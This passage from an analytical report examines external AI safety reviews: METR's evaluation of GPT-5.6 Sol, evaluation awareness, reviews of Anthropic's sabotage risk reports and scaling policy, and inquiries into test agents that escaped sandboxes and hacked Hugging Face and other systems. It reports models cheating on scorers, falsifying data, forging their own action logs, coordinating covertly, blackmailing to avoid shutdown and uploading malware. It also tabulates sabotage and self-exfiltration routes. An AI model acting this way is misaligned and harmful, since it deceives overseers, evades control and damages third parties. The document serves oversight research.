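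The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own test contributed little to it. OpenAI supplied part of the evidence, and an argument from the trend is weakest when a model improves much faster than expected, which is the case that matters most. Some critics of the time horizon would readily accept METR's conclusion because they think the measure exaggerates what AI can do. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human sample is small and biased. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. If they are right, a long time horizon is weak evidence that a model can replace researchers. Their objections are less reassuring to someone relying on a low score, because a model that cheats or holds back can still do more than its score suggests.

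The terms of the evaluation also limit how much the public can rely on it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

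### When a model recognises a test

METR's test measured what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but many safety claims are about what a model tends to do, such as whether it will deceive its users or sabotage research. Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for testing these claims, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

Evaluators usually look for this by counting how often the model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

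In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing. Because of this and the high rate of awareness, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was well aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic by using 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step, let the new model continue from there, and had another AI system simulate the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which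 either model had expressed awareness, the reduction was 57%, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness could.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it could attack outside targets, and in some runs it did. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking harmful actions. A model that attacks whenever it thinks a target is fake will do real damage when it is wrong.

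Rates from different studies are hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models can tell test transcripts from records of ordinary use. It found that the ranking of models could change depending on which model had produced the ordinary records, and that a prompt that drew out one model's awareness well could do little better than chance on another.

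Counts based on the chain of thought depend on the model writing down what affects its behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

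Some researchers think tests still provide useful evidence about behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. He also said it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond a test's specific settings.

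### What evaluators propose

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch this cheating, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed few faults, because training might have taught it to hide them. METR argues that a test shortly before release cannot distinguish a model that has improved from one that has learned to avoid detection, and that an evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems, including training records, to tell the difference. METR also supports OpenAI's practice of not penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, since penalties could teach it to conceal its intentions.

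Other proposals would improve the tests themselves. Li and colleagues have released software that lets evaluators check how easily models recognise a given test. OpenAI is studying methods that read a model's internal activations instead of its written reasoning. Evaluators also need more time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra's biological abilities, but NPR reports that SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

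METR has also begun to replace the test, which was too limited for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives new results for public models. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

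Longer tasks will not make it possible to measure very high reliability, which matters for safety because a single rare failure can cause a disaster. In a January post, METR (2026) estimated that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The test METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol had 228 tasks in total.

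## METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

A developer has to argue that a model is safe enough to use from its test scores, its safeguards and the developer's experience with earlier models, because test scores alone do not establish this. An outside reviewer can check the argument premise by premise, asking whether the evidence is adequate, whether the reasoning holds, and how much the conclusion depends on each premise. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage.

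### Anthropic's argument

In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might falsify an experiment. The definition excludes harm that people deliberately cause with a model. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, because it did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a figure.

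Anthropic's safety framework did not yet require such a report for Opus 4, and the company wrote it as practice for more capable models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had brought the risk below a preset level, when they only wanted to describe how much risk there was. The work took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman (2025) in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

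The argument has three general premises:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. It still made occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic, for example.
2. Opus 4 can't reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to. In one test, Anthropic gave the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it was unable to avoid mentioning the secret task.
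3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic looked for such goals with well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction. In extreme invented scenarios, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down, but it nearly always did so openly.

These premises give more protection against some kinds of sabotage than others. The model will probably fail or give itself away if a plan requires difficult actions, and a model without lasting goals is unlikely to carry out a plan that requires harmful actions in many separate conversations. Anthropic therefore rated nine routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its hardest action would be. It also rated how much protection came from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and from monitoring.

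| Route | Frequency needed | Complexity | Protection from lack of dangerous goals | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few key safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
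| Leaking the company's secrets | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Leaks are the weak point, since a model would need little skill to cause one and would have to misbehave only once or a few times. Anthropic acknowledged this but thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct routes.

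Anthropic also listed circumstances that would put the argument in doubt. One is a new model whose reasoning is ahead of Opus 4's by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Another is a deployment on one of the nine routes in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. A verifier can use these conditions to tell when the argument no longer applies. The argument covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released when it published the report in October 2025.

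### What METR received and what it uncovered

METR began its official review on 20 August with an unredacted draft of the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also supplied a draft critique by its stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR could talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

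METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. For example, Anthropic had to state whether it had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether it had ever seen the model deliberately underperform during training. METR asked Anthropic to make the answers available to Anthropic's employees, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen them. If their accounts differed from the company's, METR would know that something was wrong. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one employee before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

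The checklist led to the review's most important discovery. Anthropic's case depended heavily on Opus 4 revealing any sabotage in its chain of thought. That evidence is much weaker if training has penalised the model for writing down harmful thoughts. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that this might be wrong. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged that "internal miscommunications" had come to light only because of METR's questions. It also said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

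No one could have found this error by reading the public report or testing the model from outside. Anthropic seems not to have known about it either, so the review did more than confirm what the company already believed.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and that each of the nine routes contributed little to it. METR fully accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on such tasks and had no lasting dangerous goals.

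METR's main objection was that some deception may not require written reasoning. A model might learn through training to instinctively pursue a bad goal, or to instinctively behave well whenever it recognises a test. Evidence that Opus 4 can't secretly plan a complex task does not rule this out. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in its alignment tests, which supplied much of the evidence about the model's goals.

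METR also criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had rated the complexity of some routes, mainly sabotaging key safety experiments and poisoning training data. The ratings matter because, if poisoning the data were actually easy, the model's poor performance on hard tasks would offer little protection.

Some smaller disagreements were about how to interpret an experiment. Anthropic had penalised Opus 4 during training when it caught the model cheating on coding tasks, which could teach a model either to stop cheating or to hide it better. To find out which happened, Anthropic compared how often a classifier flagged cheating in the model's reasoning and comments with how often it flagged cheating in full transcripts. The two rates moved together. Anthropic took this as a sign of real improvement, because a model learning to hide its cheating should stop mentioning it before it stopped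 doing it. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows which rate would fall faster if a model was learning to conceal cheating in both places.

METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's success at detecting misalignment that researchers had deliberately trained into test models. The planted behaviours were common and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one.

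METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no sign of such deception. This is reasonable for Opus 4, but the agreement won't automatically carry over to more capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has an estimated time horizon of many hours, while Opus 4 struggled after tens of minutes.

METR left several things unchecked. Anthropic's argument relied on experience with Sonnet 3.7, so it assumed that Opus 4 was not a huge jump from that predecessor. Anthropic supported this assumption with an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, but METR could not directly verify the estimate. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour, but decided that the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to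 detect. Anthropic reported finding no worrying incidents, but METR could not tell how much that meant without better records of how the company had looked for them. Because METR held only one interview and received mostly written answers, it would also have had trouble catching a company that set out to deceive it.

### Who controlled what the public could read

Anthropic decided what to redact from its report, but METR saw both the full and public versions and could comment publicly on the redactions. METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified on balance, since they mostly covered information about training methods and differences between models that could help competitors. METR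 also confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly confident that Anthropic had not quietly changed other passages.

The only redactions material to METR's assessment were the computing estimate and details of how the models differed. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep them private, and persuaded it to say publicly what kind of information it had withheld. The public still could not see the estimate, and METR could not verify it.

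METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. Both sides understood informally that this was to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. METR did not state in its review whether anyone had paid it for the work, which readers would need to know to judge its independence.

The published review lists nine minor and three significant problems. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant ones, many of which Anthropic fixed before publication. The fixes improved the report, but as a result the public saw the argument mainly in its corrected form.

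### A narrower review at OpenAI

METR had a much smaller role in OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards or add dangerous skills. OpenAI therefore trained its own versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that these versions did not reach its "High" threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the methods used in these experiments. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations could cover only better tests and better ways of drawing out the model's abilities, and had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

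METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. METR's breakdown adds up to eight implemented recommendations, but METR reports that OpenAI claimed nine. OpenAI also consulted SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers.

Many of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a "High" rating could depend on that test. OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures and a similar new test with unpublished questions. It also reported how often the model failed because it refused to answer. It rejected proposals to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, to score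 the model on the best of several attempts on every test, and to compare refusals between open and closed models.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for a "High" rating. It said it used "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but it did not show them to METR. METR could therefore confirm that the tests had improved, but not what result would have counted as a failure. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account, and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper. In the Anthropic review, by contrast, METR could describe how the company's account had changed under questioning.

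### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. In the previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest safety standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them on its own.

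Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if Anthropic clearly has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to do the same.

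In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

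Anthropic's reasoning is strongest if a pause would do nothing to slow its rivals. But the company also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before the pledge had required it to stop. A promise that binds only when it is easy to keep gives outsiders much less to rely on. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

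The new policy replaces the old pledge with more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose important departures from the practices in the previous report. GovAI considers this a real gain in transparency, though it still depends largely on Anthropic's own account.

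Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not properly assess the conclusion. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build, but did not speed up research in this way, would not trigger a mandatory review.

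When a review takes place, it must address the same questions as METR's pilot, including whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer must have relevant expertise, hold no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. These rules do not expressly forbid paying the reviewer a fee. The reviewer has 30 days to comment, so its findings may arrive after Anthropic has made its decision.

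Later changes strengthened some checks and weakened others. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewer. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff, who could object if the public version hid too much. By July, the policy guaranteed unredacted reports only to a minimum of 200 employees, while the rest would get a version with minimal redactions.

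### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. One of the main premises of its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 is that the model can't undermine the company's alignment tests. METR had found Anthropic's 2025 argument weak on this point.

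In March, METR (2026) published reviews of Anthropic's original report of 11 February and a revised version from 3 March. It expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR repeated this approach in May for part of Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed both the original text and the planned changes, and advised readers to use its review of the original. This improves on the 2025 pilot because readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic made corrections. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below even a lower threshold for automating AI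 research, so its policy probably did not require the review.

METR also negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of how several companies use AI internally. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, but METR warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

A review can also lose its value when practice changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists the exposure of models' chains of thought to grading pressure during training among the lapses covered in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR had uncovered this problem through its questions a year earlier, and Anthropic said it had moved away from it. The policy's disclosure rule may have worked as intended here, but the earlier assurance had not prevented a recurrence.

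### A sound argument and a kept promise

METR's reviews assess whether Anthropic's account of the risk is right. Whether Anthropic has kept its commitments is a separate question, and the answer can change when the company rewrites those commitments.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was trivial and the reason is plausible, but the new policy allows a five-month gap between tests that would have broken the old rule.

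The same thing could happen with much higher stakes. Suppose Anthropic built a model that could not automate AI research but could help expert teams create a new kind of biological weapon. Suppose also that its safeguards did not keep the risk acceptable, and that no competitor was close to having a similar model, so the old exception would not apply. The 2025 pledge ruled out deploying such a model. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, and treats anything stronger as a recommendation for the industry. It could admit the danger in a Risk Report, argue that the benefits justified it, and deploy the model with the approval of its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. An outside reviewer might find the report honest and well argued, and a compliance reviewer might find that Anthropic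 had followed every step, even though the model was still dangerous.

Version 3.0 would not require an outside review of this Risk Report. If one took place, the reviewer could object in public, since the policy calls for comments on the overall level of risk, but Anthropic would not have to follow the advice. The annual compliance review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so a compliance reviewer could also compare the company's conduct with earlier versions and report which promises it had kept and which it had replaced.

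## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR assessed a prediction that a model would do no serious harm. After models that OpenAI was testing caused harm in July 2026, METR investigated what had happened and why.

OpenAI was running several models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking flawed software. Each agent could use tools and work alone for hours or days. Some of them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's forensic analysis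 found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, and eight days later named METR and Redwood Research as outside assessors of the models' behaviour. The two nonprofits took part at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. The team was due to spend two days in OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days.

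METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but OpenAI gave the team free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. The speed of the work depended on this help.

OpenAI also defined the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that question, since the answer might shift some of the blame from its models to the test. But the question was fair, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken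 in the way the task requires, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement left out several questions that matter more for future safety:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the intruders got
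- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, though it agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. According to the report's opening, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers have no earlier draft, so they cannot judge how much those edits softened the report.

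### Six days with the records

The team had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After sorting, these came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which included the raw chains of thought. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

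For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps reconstruct an attack but makes attackers look more common than they were. On the third visit, the team received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any GPT-5.6 Sol or main-model agent that had used the board during the incident.

To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set recorded only a little over 90% of that activity. The check is weaker evidence about messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication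 through the same internal system, but the team did not examine that estimate carefully.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared on the board. The 90% figure therefore describes only agents that had already found a group of others working on ways to cheat. It doesn't measure how often a model would start such an attack or what the remaining agents would have done if they had found the board.

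For some facts, the investigators relied on an attestation, a formal statement by a company that something is true. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team saw no sign of redaction. But in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Every case the team found was a small, obvious trial, though the team could not rule out more skilful forgeries, which would have been harder to find.

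Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' conduct look more excusable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Using another developer's model would have removed that particular doubt, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

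### Inferring a motive

Early accounts described the attack as a theft of test answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their work operated.

The investigators' argument starts from the fact that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks within hours of setting up the board, about two days before the break-in. The agents' chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to fail them for cheating. So they looked for a way to fool it, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would give them clues. One of the main coordinating agents seems to have lost interest in the attack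 once it found no link to its own task. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer it had.

This distinction affects what a developer should do. Better protection of the answers would deal with theft, but it would not stop agents from trying to deceive whatever is checking them. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the cases the team saw, the agents wrote about tampering with records to trick an automated scorer and never to trick people. But the agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway because it would help the group.

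All of this rests on what the agents wrote. They wrote openly about cheating, which makes their writing good evidence, but the reason they gave for an action may not be the real one. Experiments can help separate bad intent from bad judgement. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that often cheated by writing the answers to its practice problems into its solution. The model stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests that it had been careless rather than deceitful. An experiment like this requires access to the model, but the investigators could not run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

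### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published its own 37-page report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published their 91-page report. OpenAI's report attributes the incident primarily to an internal-only research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two reports agree about who was responsible, but this is only weak confirmation because OpenAI had supplied the investigators' data and drew on their work for its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task.

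The company's report covers much more. OpenAI dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in and calls the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admits it missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe. The outside investigators can support them only in part. They requested one transcript from 26 June, which showed agents already leaving each other messages. They also report that OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after agent activity had caused an outage, and approved new experiments two days later,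 but much of that chronology comes from OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also makes claims that are more favourable to the company. It states that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, and it sets out a plan for tighter network security, more monitoring of chains of thought and changes to training. The agreement excluded these points, although they are the ones on which an independent opinion would be most useful to customers and regulators.

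The outside investigators analyzed motive and checked the records themselves. OpenAI could have studied motive on its own, but it could not have given the public an independent view of whether its records were complete. The investigators also published a long account of the reasons their findings might be wrong, including their reliance on an AI analyst they did not fully trust.

### METR's method for investigating incidents

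Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and what it did to avoid detection. METR collects incidents from public documents, its own tests and what companies tell it privately, so the collection can't show how common such incidents are.

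In the proposed investigation, investigators would first establish what happened, using questions close to the first six in the OpenAI inquiry, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by searching the training data for similar behaviour and checking whether training had rewarded it. They might also train a model without part of the data to see whether it still misbehaved. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts first.

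*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had argued a year earlier for collecting structured information about what agents do when something goes wrong. METR proposes much deeper access. The table compares METR's proposal with the access the investigators had at OpenAI and with an agreement that METR later signed with Anthropic.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic agreement |
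|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Use of the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not stated |
| Transcripts | Complete, or a way to reconstruct the events | About 1,300, plus the message board | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
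| Causes in training | Included | Excluded | Not stated |

The OpenAI inquiry was therefore a quick, narrow one. It answered the first part of METR's list reasonably well but did not address the second.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, it announced that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The tests should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left it available.

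METR's inquiry exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search for incidents before METR published anything. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its first search missed a group of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling a complete set of records for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

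Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It changed its view after experiments in which it restarted a model partway through its transcript with some of the evidence altered.

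The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use worldwide. When Anthropic strengthened the signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

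Another model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. A single transcript can therefore make a model look more careful than it usually is, and rerunning OpenAI's research model in the same way might have changed the outside investigators' view of its motives. Anthropic also had a problem like the one the investigators had with their AI analyst. One of its new AI systems for monitoring chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

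These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and METR's job is to test them. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the speed of the company's AI research and is separate from the incident inquiry, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR does not appear to have published any results from the inquiry by mid-November.

### Does an inquiry after the harm come too late?

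Incidents can reveal behavior that planned tests miss. Anthropic's testing before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly, and had never included an exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Anthropic built one after the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the figures may not apply to real systems. Anthropic can repeat the test on every later model.

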